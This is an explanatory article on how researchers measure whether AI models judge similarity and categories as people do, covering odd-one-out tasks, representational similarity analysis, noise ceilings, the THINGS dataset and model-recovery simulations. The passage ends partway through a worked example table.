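# Measuring whether an AI model groups things as people do: similarity and category judgments, from the average person to the individual user

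## Similarity tasks and how they are scored

A similarity judgment is an answer to a question such as how alike two things are, or which of three things is the odd one out. People often disagree. Suppose the three things are dinner with the boss, drinks with friends and a team meeting. One person might pick the meeting because the other two are evenings with food and drink, while another might pick drinks with friends because the other two are work.

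Suppose both people have told an AI assistant to hold their calls during dinner with the boss, and it now has to decide whether to hold calls during the drinks or during the meeting. Besides a record of each person's past choices, the assistant needs information about which situations that person treats as alike, because the dinner is a guide to the drinks for one user and to the meeting for the other. A person's construal of a situation is how they interpret it, including which other situations they think it resembles.

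A representation is the way a person or model encodes things, so that some count as alike and others as different. Researchers can't observe a person's representation directly, so they choose a task and infer the representation from the person's judgments. They can give a model the same task. Representational alignment is the degree to which the person and the model treat the same things as alike and as different. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler et al., 2025) surveys research on it in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Some of that work only measures the alignment between two systems, some maps both into a shared space, and some changes one system to make it more like the other.

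### Four ways to collect judgments

In pairwise rating, a participant sees two items and rates how alike they are, say from 1 to 9. Rating every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 ratings. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, count 45 ratings for 10 items, 1,225 for 50 and 4,950 for 100. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, found that students in Leuven took just over seven minutes to rate all 120 pairs of 16 pictures from one category, such as sports or vegetables, and about 23 minutes to rate the 496 pairs of 32 birds. Over long sessions people tire, and what they mean by a 6 can drift. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database*, a study of rock images, mentions both problems.

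The odd-one-out task uses no rating scale. The participant sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The participant decides which of the three possible pairs is most alike, and the remaining item is the odd one out. Nobody has to decide whether a suit and a car are a 2 or a 3, so differences in how people use rating scales don't affect the answers. However, each answer holds little information, because it shows that one pair is more alike than the other two but not by how much. There are also a great many triplets, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 for n items.

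Researchers therefore sample the triplets and usually pool many people's answers. *Dynamics of visual object coding within and across the hemispheres* used 36 items, which make 7,140 possible triplets, and each student answered 400 drawn at random. For each answer, the researchers coded the chosen item as different from each of the other two (1) and the remaining pair as alike (0). They then combined the trials of all 21 students who had the same instructions, which gave about 40 codes for every pair of items. One student's 400 answers give only about two per pair, too few to tell a personal view from a mistaken click. Instructions also vary. One group in that study had to pick the item that looked different, and another the item that was conceptually different, while participants in *From photos to sketches* could use any basis they liked. The latter study scored the similarity of two objects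 as the share of triplets containing both in which people chose the third object as the odd one out.

In an arrangement task, the participant drags items around a screen until similar ones lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. The method is fast because moving one item changes its distance to all the others. The Leuven students arranged 16 pictures in just over three minutes and 32 in about seven. But a screen has only two dimensions. If someone compares social occasions by how formal they are, how much they concern work and how well the guests know each other, the arrangement can show only two of the three. To get around this, Kriegeskorte and Mur have the person arrange many smaller subsets. A program picks items that were too close together in earlier rounds to compare reliably, then estimates a single set of dissimilarities from all the arrangements.

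The distance between two items on the screen also depends on which other items are shown with them. *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* notes that people who arrange apples in one trial and backpacks in another will probably spread both sets over the available space, so the distances don't show whether two particular apples are more alike than two particular backpacks.

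Category sorting asks the participant to put items into groups, or to say whether an item belongs to a named category such as "work events". It needs one placement per item. One person's sort shows only whether two items share a pile, so a pair that almost went together looks the same as a pair with nothing in common. Kriegeskorte and Mur add that the first few items sorted may determine the piles used for the rest.

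| Task | Judgments for n items | 16 items | 50 items | What one answer gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 1,225 | A graded similarity for one pair |
| Odd-one-out | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, usually sampled | 560 | 19,600 | The most similar of three pairs |
| Arrangement | n placements, more with repeated subsets | 16 | 50 | Graded distances to every item on the screen |
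| Category sorting | n placements | 16 | 50 | Same group or different group |

### How a model makes an odd-one-out choice

A chatbot can answer any of these questions in words, as a person would. Researchers can also infer a model's answers from its embedding of each item, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, take embeddings from the last layer of image-processing neural networks. Muttenthaler and colleagues build embeddings from human judgments, by searching for the lists of numbers that best predict people's odd-one-out choices.

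Cosine similarity compares the directions in which two embeddings, or lists of numbers, point. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings can have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two, the first for how much a situation has to do with work and the second for how sociable it is. A model might encode dinner with the boss as (3, 4), drinks with friends as (0, 5) and the team meeting as (5, 0), all of which have length 5. The cosine is (3 × 0 + 4 × 5)/(5 × 5) = 0.8 for dinner and drinks, 0.6 for dinner and the meeting, and 0 for drinks and the meeting. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction. Muttenthaler and colleagues and Avitan and Golan use the inner product, which is the same sum without the division, so longer lists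 count for more. Both measures treat similarity as closeness in a space, an assumption that the psychologist Amos Tversky disputed in the 1970s.

Dinner and drinks are the most similar pair, so the model's odd one out is the meeting. People are less predictable than that, and researchers allow for it by turning the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax rule. Each pair has a weight, w = e^(S/T), where S is the pair's similarity and e is about 2.718. The chance that item a is the odd one out is the weight of the pair it does not belong to, as a share of all three weights:

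P(a is the odd one out) = w(bc) / [w(ab) + w(ac) + w(bc)]

Item a is likely to be chosen as the odd one out when the other two are very similar. The lower the temperature, T, the more strongly the model favors the most likely choice. In the example, T = 0.1 gives the meeting an 88% chance of being the odd one out, the drinks 12% and the dinner almost none. At T = 1, the chances are 44%, 36% and 20%. The order is the same at any temperature. Avitan and Golan tuned T for each of their models until choices sampled from its probabilities varied about as much as people's choices do.

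The simplest score is accuracy, the share of trials on which the person picked the item that the model rated most probable. Researchers who fit a model to data usually use log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gave to the person's choice. At T = 0.1, the model above gave the drinks a probability of only 12%, so its score drops sharply if the person picked them. Doubling the work number in every list changes dinner to (6, 4) and the meeting to (10, 0). Their cosine rises to 0.83 and the cosine of dinner and drinks falls to 0.55, which makes the drinks the odd one out. The same embedding can therefore fit either person's choice, depending on how its dimensions are weighted.

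### Comparing whole sets of judgments

Comparing choices one at a time works well for triplets. With ratings or arrangements, researchers can compare all the judgments at once using a dissimilarity matrix, a table of how different a person or model judges each pair of items to be. Correlating two systems' matrices is called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

The approach grew out of work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who in 1962 described a computer program for multidimensional scaling, which places items as points in a space using little more than the order of their similarities. Sucholutsky and colleagues trace the measurement of representational alignment to a 1970 paper by Shepard and Susan Chipman, and to Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Kriegeskorte's group wanted to test computer models against brain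 recordings, but it was hard to establish which unit of a model corresponded to which point in a brain scan. Dissimilarity matrices avoid this problem because two matrices over the same items can be compared cell by cell, whether they come from a brain, a model or a set of ratings.

In this example, the two people from the beginning also consider a fourth item, D, which is a call to a parent. Each person rates the six pairs for dissimilarity, with 9 as the most different. The table also ranks each person's ratings from most alike (1) to most different (6).

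| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Rank, person 1 | Rank, person 2 | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner and drinks (AB) | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Dinner and meeting (AC) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Dinner and call (AD) | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Drinks and meeting (BC) | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Drinks and call (BD) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Meeting and call (CD) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

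The squared differences add up to 30. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6S/[m(m² − 1)], where S is that sum and m is the number of pairs. The result here is 1 − 180/210, or 0.14. A value of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The two people agree that drinks and the meeting are furthest apart, and that drinks and a call to a parent are fairly close. Pairs that involve the dinner account for 26 of the 30 in the sum of squared differences.

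In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend correlating ranks because there is seldom reason to assume a linear relationship between the dissimilarities in two systems. With ranks, it also doesn't matter if one person never gives a rating above 5. They prefer Kendall's tau-a to Spearman's coefficient when some of the models predict many ties, as a model made only of categories does, because Spearman's can rank such a crude model above the true one.

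Four items are too few to support a conclusion. The six dissimilarities are not independent, since every item appears in three of them. Researchers therefore shuffle the item labels of one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled matrix matches the other matrix as well as the original does. Four labels can be ordered in only 24 ways, and the software of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 items for this test.

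### Reliability and the noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.14 between two people's ratings could mean that they see their social lives differently, or that one of them rated carelessly. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the test-retest reliability, which is how well a person's answers match their own answers on another day. Kriegeskorte and Mur had four volunteers judge 12 shapes in two sessions, two to four days apart, and the matrices from their arrangement method correlated at 0.93 between sessions. That figure seems to be for the volunteers' averaged matrices, so each person was probably less consistent, and shapes are also simpler to compare than dinners and meetings.

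Agreement between people is a separate quantity. In *The representational space of observed actions*, participants arranged everyday actions, and the researchers correlated each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.61. The person with the lowest correlation may have an unusual view of actions or may have been careless, and only a second session could show which. If the same unusual answers recurred, they would be person-specific structure, the stable part of one person's judgments that the group average does not share.

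Split-half reliability measures how consistent the average matrix is across groups of participants. The researcher randomly divides the participants into two halves, averages the matrices within each half, and correlates the two averages. This correlation, r, underestimates the reliability of the full group's average because each half has only half the people, so the Spearman-Brown formula corrects it to 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.79 becomes 0.88. With 24 people per category for each method, Verheyen and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.96 for pairwise rating and 0.88 for arrangement. They estimate that it would take about 84 people per category for arrangement to be as reliable as rating with 24.

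Even a reliability of 0.88 leaves room for large differences between people. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that an average over 24 people can be that reliable when any two of them correlate at only about 0.23.

A reliable average also depends on the task that produced it. In *The spatial arrangement method of measuring similarity can capture high-dimensional, semantic structures*, Richie, White and colleagues (2020) collected both ratings and arrangements for eight categories of words. Each method had a split-half reliability above 0.9, but the two averages correlated at only 0.71. They suggest that different people arranged the words along different pairs of dimensions, so the pooled arrangements had more dimensions than any one participant's. Verheyen and colleagues found closer agreement between the two averages (0.87 to 0.95), but much lower agreement between individual people's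 matrices (0.27 to 0.51). No participant in that study judged the same category by both methods, so the lower figures reflect differences between people as well as between methods. Verheyen and colleagues still recommend pairwise rating for studying individuals, which seems right given how much a single arrangement leaves out.

The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score a model could reach, based on how well people's answers predict one another. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. The upper bound is the highest average correlation that any single matrix can have with the participants' matrices, when that matrix is computed from all of them. The lower bound is the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean of the others' matrices. In the four-situation example, averaging the two people's ranks gives a ranking that correlates at 0.71 with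 each of them. No other ranking does better on average, so the upper bound is 0.71. Leaving one person out leaves only the other, so the lower bound is the correlation between the two people, 0.14. The wide gap between the bounds shows that two people are too few to estimate the ceiling precisely.

Avitan and Golan estimated the ceiling for odd-one-out choices from 30 people who judged the same 1,000 triplets. For each triplet, they compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29. The two matched 67.8% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

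A model that reaches such a ceiling has excellent group-level agreement, which means it matches judgments averaged or pooled over many people. Averaging tends to raise scores by itself because it cancels noise. Individual fit is how well a model matches one person's judgments. A model that exactly reproduced the averaged ranking of the four situations would treat the dinner and the meeting as the closest pair among A, B and C, so it would pick the drinks as the odd one out. That would match person 2's choice but not person 1's.

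A model fitted to one person could score above 67.8%. The remaining 32.2% includes slips and changes of mind, which no model could predict, but also any lasting differences between that person and the majority, which the model could learn. The share of each depends on how consistently the person answers, and measuring that requires showing them the same triplets twice.

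## The THINGS odd-one-out experiments and the average person

Many comparisons between people and AI models use the same set of odd-one-out choices, described in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023). The choices concern objects from the THINGS database, which covers 1,854 kinds of object with names in American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for short online tasks, saw photographs of three objects side by side and clicked the odd one out, without being told what should count as odd. They typically took just under three seconds per choice and earned ten cents for 20 choices.

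The workers made 5.5 million choices. Hebart and colleagues discarded about 15%, from workers who answered too fast, clicked in repetitive patterns or gave more than three different ages. That left 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices cover only 0.44% of them, and most of the triplets in the data were judged only once. Each pair of objects came up about eight times on average, with a different third object nearly every time.

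Eight answers are too few to measure how similar two particular objects are. The data are useful only if a few properties, such as being food or being made of metal, explain most choices, because then the answer to one triplet also helps predict the answers to many others.

### How SPoSE turns choices into dimensions

Hebart and colleagues found those properties with SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). The method gives every object a number for each dimension and predicts choices from these numbers with the inner product and the softmax rule, at a temperature of 1. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which introduced SPoSE, explains why the third object matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks.

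A fixed list of numbers for each object can reproduce this. Suppose the dimensions are food, drink and furniture, and the tomato is (1.5, 0, 0), milk (1, 1, 0), wine (1, 1.5, 0) and the table (0, 0, 2). The inner product of tomato and milk is 1.5, and both have an inner product of 0 with the table. The table is the odd one out with a probability of e^1.5/(e^1.5 + 1 + 1), or 69%. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine have the highest inner product, 2.5, and the tomato becomes the most likely odd one out, at 58%.

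SPoSE has to find such numbers without knowing what the dimensions are. It starts by giving each object 90 random numbers between 0 and 1. For each triplet in the training data, it calculates the probability of the choice that the worker made, and it then adjusts the numbers, over many rounds, to make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ log P(the worker's choice) + λ Σ x

The first sum runs over the choices and gets smaller as the predictions improve. The second adds up every number x in every object's list, and λ sets its weight. Because of this penalty, a number stays close to zero unless raising it improves the predictions enough. The method also forbids negative numbers, so an object either has a property to some degree or lacks it. Most objects end up at or near zero on most dimensions, which makes it fairly easy to see what the objects with high numbers on a dimension have in common.

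After training, Hebart and colleagues removed every dimension on which no object reached 0.1. The result depends slightly on the random starting numbers, so they ran the procedure 72 times and kept the run whose dimensions recurred most reliably in the others. That run had 66 dimensions, and Hebart labeled each one by hand. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), a paper on multimodal models (ones that take images as well as text), lists the labels, which include "food-related", "animal-related", "red", "tubular", "valuable or precious" and "feminine (stereotypical)".

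The number of dimensions depends on the data and the method, so 66 is not fundamental. An earlier set of 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions, and some of the 66 came from splitting these, for example into "plant-related" and "green". The extra data did not improve accuracy in predicting new choices, which went from 64.6% to 64.1%, but it improved predictions of similarity within categories such as animals or vehicles in seven of eight datasets. Muttenthaler and colleagues matched SPoSE's accuracy on the smaller set using VICE, which has a different rule for discarding dimensions and kept 44 on average, compared with 52 for SPoSE.

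The dimensions themselves seem to depend less on the method. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a matrix of similarities instead of individual choices. The paper applies its method to THINGS and several other datasets, and reports that the resulting dimensions match those from methods built for one particular task.

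### Image models before and after fitting

An image network's own embeddings predict people's choices rather poorly. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP, a network trained to pair images with captions. It matched the THINGS choices 43.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023) compared many image networks and found that a network's training data and training objective affected its agreement with people more than its architecture did. The researchers also found a simple correction that greatly improves agreement without changing the network. They learned a table of numbers, W, and multiplied each embedding by it before comparing embeddings. If a and b are the embeddings of two images, their similarity becomes the inner product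 of Wa and Wb. Each number in the new embedding is a weighted sum of the old ones, so W can strengthen some properties and weaken others, much as doubling the work number changed the odd one out among the dinner, the drinks and the meeting.

This linear transform substantially raised agreement on images that the researchers had not used to fit it. Much of the information needed to predict people's choices was therefore already in the networks, but with the wrong weights. The network with the best score after fitting may not be the one most like people, a possibility that Avitan and Golan tested with simulations. The researchers also fitted the transform to everyone's choices together, so its weights are those of the average participant.

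Chen and colleagues tried a different correction, training networks to reproduce the relationships between objects in volunteers' brain scans. This raised CLIP's agreement with the THINGS choices to 49.9%. Those were the pooled choices of Mechanical Turk workers, not the choices of the people they had scanned, so the result isn't evidence that a network trained on someone's brain scans fits that person better than it fits anyone else.

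AligNet uses the linear transform as the first step in retraining whole networks. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues aimed to correct a weakness in image networks, which are fairly good at fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but poor at broad ones. In one network, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar colors, textures or backgrounds.

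The 4.7 million human choices concern only one photograph per kind of object, so the researchers used them to build a teacher model that could produce many more judgments:

1. They took a large image network and fitted a transform to the THINGS choices, so that the teacher matched people's uncertainty as well as their answers. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%.
2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and grouped the images into clusters that it treated as similar. They used the clusters to draw triplets in which two images tended to be more closely related than the third.
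3. The teacher gave each triplet three probabilities, one for each possible odd one out.
4. They trained other image networks, the students, until the students' probabilities came close to the teacher's.

The students' accuracy on THINGS rose by between 21% and 74% of its starting value. To test broad and fine distinctions separately, the researchers collected a new set of human choices called Levels. Each of its triplets has images from three very different categories, three images from the same category, or two from one category and one from another.

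| Images in the triplet | Before AligNet training | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| From the same category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains are for the broad distinctions, as the researchers expected. On these, the students agree with people more than people agree with one another, which is possible because the correct answer to each triplet is the one that most participants gave. Suppose six out of ten people choose the suit as the odd one out, two the flamingo and two the car. A model that chooses the suit is scored as correct, while any one person has only a 60% chance of matching the majority, and two of the ten picked at random agree 38% of the time. A score above 61.9% therefore means that the model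 is closer to the typical answer than a typical person is, but it contains no information about people who, like the four in this example, chose something else.

Moving a model toward the average can still help everyone. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that when an AligNet model and an unaligned model gave different answers, every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model. But each model gave every participant the same answers, so the comparison shows only that the average is a better starting point than an unfitted network. The training also improved the student models' accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons when they had to learn new classes of image from one example each.

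AligNet models have one fixed set of similarities, although researchers have since made versions that change with context.

### Language and multimodal models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two chatbots the 4.7 million THINGS triplets. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while GPT-3.5 received the name and a short definition of each object. The researchers then ran SPoSE on each model's choices, as Hebart and colleagues had done with people's, and kept 66 dimensions for each to compare the three sets.

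Forty-two of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of GPT-3.5's correlated at more than 0.4 with a dimension from the human data. All three sets had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The main differences concerned appearance. The human data had dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things, and neither model had close equivalents. The models had narrower categories instead, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats. In one triplet, people seemed to choose by color while GPT-3.5 chose by whether the objects were protective. This is partly a result of the test, since GPT-3.5 was given only definitions, and its answers came closer to people's when the researchers gave it descriptions of the actual photographs.

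In the paper, SPoSE used each model's own dimensions to predict its choices, and was right for 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices and 63.4% of Gemini's. These accuracies measure how predictable each model's choices were, not how often the model agreed with people.

Whether researchers use a model's answers or its embeddings also affects the result. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared two open models' verbal answers with similarities calculated from the models' embeddings. For Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, the similarity matrix based on its answers correlated with the human matrix at 0.70, and the one based on its embeddings at only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.49. A low score from embeddings therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot will answer differently from people.

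In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues tested 77 models with public weights, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, to find out what makes some more human-like than others. They chose 128 THINGS objects and asked each model 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to the lion: the banjo or the car?" From the answers, they built a 30-dimensional embedding for each model. They then rotated, resized and shifted each embedding to bring the objects as close as possible to their positions in the human embedding. The score is 1 minus the remaining squared distance, as a share of the total variation in the human embedding.

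Instruction tuning (additional training in following instructions) was the best predictor of a high score. Wider internal layers and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) also predicted higher scores. Larger models did better on average, but size added little to the prediction once the researchers accounted for the other characteristics. Training on images as well as text predicted slightly lower scores, though few of the 77 models had such training. Instruction tuning also mattered when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions. These are correlations among existing models, and the researchers say that establishing the causes would require training models that differ in only one respect.

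Studdiford and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which is much more capable than the open models. Several open models with far lower scores on standard benchmarks agreed with people more than GPT-5.4 did. Agreement was also surprisingly high for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding. Across the open models, benchmark scores and agreement with people tend to rise together, with a correlation of up to 0.74. But the GPT-5.4 result suggests the most capable models won't necessarily be the closest to the average person. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than GPT-5.4, and we can't tell from high benchmark scores alone how they would do on this test.

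### What 380 answers per person can show

Participants answered about 380 triplets each on average. These contain 1,140 photographs, so a typical participant saw fewer than two-thirds of the 1,854 objects and compared roughly one in 1,500 of the 1.7 million possible pairs. Building a separate SPoSE embedding for that person would require estimating about 122,000 numbers (1,854 × 66) from 380 choices.

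Learning a separate set of dimensions for each person is impractical. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained SPoSE on 5% of the earlier dataset, or around 70,000 choices, it did only slightly better than guessing. VICE did much better with the same amount, but no participant is likely to answer 70,000 triplets. An alternative is to keep the 66 shared dimensions and estimate only how much weight each person gives them. That requires 66 numbers per person, and 380 answers might be enough for a rough estimate of the most important ones. However, this would capture only differences in weights, so it couldn't represent someone who knows that two mushrooms are closely related when everyone else thinks they are quite different.

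SPoSE and VICE instead fit one embedding to all the choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues state that VICE assumes a mental representation that all participants share, and they mention that a chef may classify foods differently from other people. If a few chefs took part in the THINGS experiment, their unusual choices slightly changed the probabilities for the triplets they saw, but the model cannot connect those choices with one another. A prediction that 60% of people will choose the tomato could describe a population in which everyone is undecided, or one in which 60% always choose the tomato and 40% never do.

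The average here is taken over Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, weighted by how many triplets each person answered. Participants could do as many sets of 20 triplets as they liked, and SPoSE counts every choice equally, so someone who answered 2,000 triplets had 100 times as much influence on the dimensions as someone who answered 20.

### Why a personalized model could exceed the noise ceiling

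SPoSE predicts 64.1% of new choices, only a little below the noise ceiling. Avitan and Golan estimated the ceiling at 67.8%. Hebart and colleagues made three estimates, each with a different group of participants, which ranged from 67.7% to 68.9%. For each triplet, they calculated the share of people who gave the most common answer, then averaged these shares. They note that this method makes the ceiling slightly too high, because each person's answer helps determine which answer is most common. Avitan and Golan avoided the problem by leaving out the person they were predicting.

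With either method, the ceiling applies to models that give everyone the same answer. Such a model does best by always choosing the most common answer, so its best possible accuracy on a triplet is the share of people who choose that answer. A personalized model can give each person the answer that person is most likely to choose. Its best possible accuracy is the probability of each person's most likely answer, averaged over people. This is never lower than the best accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same answer, and it is higher whenever people differ in their most likely answer.

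If 20 of 30 people choose the suit in a triplet and 10 choose the car, the best single answer is right 67% of the time. If each person would give the same answer again tomorrow, a model personalized to each of them could be right every time, and the other 33% is entirely due to personal differences. But if each person has a two-thirds chance of choosing the suit on any day, a personalized model is also limited to 67%. One answer from each person can't distinguish these cases, and the noise ceiling is the same in both.

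The chatbots in the study by Du and colleagues are an example of the second case. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each, and its noise ceiling was 65.1%, close to that of the human participants. All the variation in GPT-3.5's answers came from a single model answering the same question differently, while the human figure comes from many people answering once each.

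Hebart and colleagues showed some participants the same triplets again after 16 to 20 others. The ceiling for predicting people from their own earlier answers was 86.3%, while people match other people's answers at most about 68% of the time. If everyone had the same probability of choosing each object and differed only by chance, people would match their own earlier answers no more often than they match other people's. A personalized model might therefore gain up to about 18 percentage points in accuracy.

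Stable differences between people probably account for only part of the gap. People took under three seconds per choice, so the second showing came only about a minute after the first, and some people will have remembered what they clicked. Others may have settled on a strategy for the session, such as going by color, that they would not use on another day. Hebart and colleagues call 86.3% an upper bound for this reason. Only repeating the trials days or weeks later could show how much of the gap comes from stable differences.

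## A simulation test of whether the best-scoring model is the right one

Fitting the table of weights, W, brings image networks closer to people's choices in the THINGS data but also makes the networks harder to tell apart. Avitan and Golan compared 20 image networks, which matched between 36.9% and 53.7% of human choices before fitting. After fitting, they matched between 50.7% and 59.6%, and no network was significantly better than all the others. The top two were trained on quite different tasks, one to match images with captions and the other to classify photographs.

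Researchers often assume that the network with the highest score represents objects most similarly to how people do. Avitan and Golan tested this assumption with model recovery. They generated artificial answers from a known model and checked whether that model got the best score.

### Artificial answers from a known network

The simulation had four steps:

1. Avitan and Golan fitted a W for each network to about 4.5 million human choices and set its temperature to give human-like variation.
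2. They picked one network as the source, drew random triplets that were not in the THINGS data, and sampled one answer to each from the source's probabilities.
3. They fitted all 20 networks to these artificial answers from scratch, including the source.
4. They measured how well each network predicted the source's answers to triplets of new images. Recovery succeeded if the source had the highest accuracy.

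Each network served as the source for 30 random sets of triplets, which makes 600 simulations for each sample size. The 18 sample sizes ranged from 50 to 4.2 million training triplets.

The source has an advantage because the W from the first step would reproduce its probabilities exactly, and the other networks may have no such W. But that W has to be learned again from noisy answers. With a few thousand training triplets, the source scored best less than 20% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. It scored best less than half the time with 100,000 triplets and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

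Recovery at the largest sample size fell to about 70% when Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, for a total of 30. The winner had the same type of training as the source (with labels, with images alone, or with images and text) 73.7% of the time. It had the same broad architecture 70.3% of the time, although there were only two architectures.

Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan cut every network's embeddings to 500 numbers. This is evidence against the explanation that networks with longer embeddings can imitate anything because they have more weights to fit. The errors were also systematic, with one version of CLIP, ResNet-50, often scoring best on answers that other networks had produced. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers.

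### Why fitting makes networks look alike

Suppose one network encodes the dinner, the drinks and the team meeting with the work and sociability numbers from the first section, and a second network uses the same numbers but doubles the work ones. The two networks give different answers for the odd one out, but a W that halves the second network's work numbers makes the two encodings identical. If researchers allow that adjustment, they cannot tell from any set of answers which network produced it.

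Avitan and Golan found a similar effect in real networks. They calculated each network's dissimilarity matrix for all 1,854 THINGS images, before and after fitting the network to the human choices. Before fitting, the matrices of different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting raised these correlations considerably, because it moved all the networks toward the same human judgments.

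Fitting changed some networks much more than others. Avitan and Golan measured the change as 1 minus the correlation between a network's own matrices before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In a regression predicting the source's lead over each rival, the lead was smaller if the source had changed a lot and larger if the rival had. This probably explains why CLIP ResNet-50 won so often, since all the sources had been fitted to human choices and it was fairly close to those choices from the start.

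The source's lead was also smaller when its fitted embeddings had a high effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Effective dimensionality equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. It is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. The dimensionality result is less certain because it was not significant when Avitan and Golan used another measure of dimensionality. The results for the amount of change held in both analyses.

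### Predicting choices and identifying the model

An obvious solution is to allow less fitting. The table shows how accurately the 20 networks predicted the human choices with each of four kinds of W. The weight counts are for a network with 1,024 numbers in each embedding.

| Fitting allowed | Weights to fit | Average accuracy | Worst to best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
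| One weight for each number | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
| 30 weighted sums of the numbers | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| Full W | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

More flexible fitting generally improves accuracy, but Avitan and Golan found that it makes model recovery worse. It also narrows the gap between the best and worst networks from about 17 percentage points to 9. The full W predicts no better on average than 30 weighted sums, so much of its flexibility seems unnecessary here.

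The right amount of fitting depends on the purpose. A flexible W is suitable if the goal is only to predict choices, since the researchers measured accuracy on images they had not used for fitting. Finding out which network is most like people requires a test on which the networks can make different errors.

The exact recovery rates apply only to these networks and this task. In a real experiment, the answers come from people, so none of the candidate networks is the true source. Even a method with perfect recovery in simulations could therefore pick a network that works quite differently from a person. A similar problem can arise with brain data. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that models that predicted brain responses with nearly equal accuracy often captured different dimensions of those responses.

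### When different features give the same similarities

Two systems can also look alike without any fitting. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical system that registers only how objects reflect light and another that registers only their shape. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from them in both, so the two systems would have similar dissimilarity matrices for these objects and a high RSA score.

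The same thing could happen with a user's situations. Suppose a person compares situations only by how much they have to do with work, and a model compares them only by how formal they are. In both cases, the dissimilarity of two situations is the difference between their scores on that one feature.

| Situation | Work | Formality | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | 10 | 9 | Both |
| Team lunch | 7 | 6 | First |
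| Coffee with a former colleague | 2 | 2 | First |
| Picnic with friends | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Pizza night with the team | 8 | 3 | Second |
| A colleague's wedding | 3 | 10 | Second |

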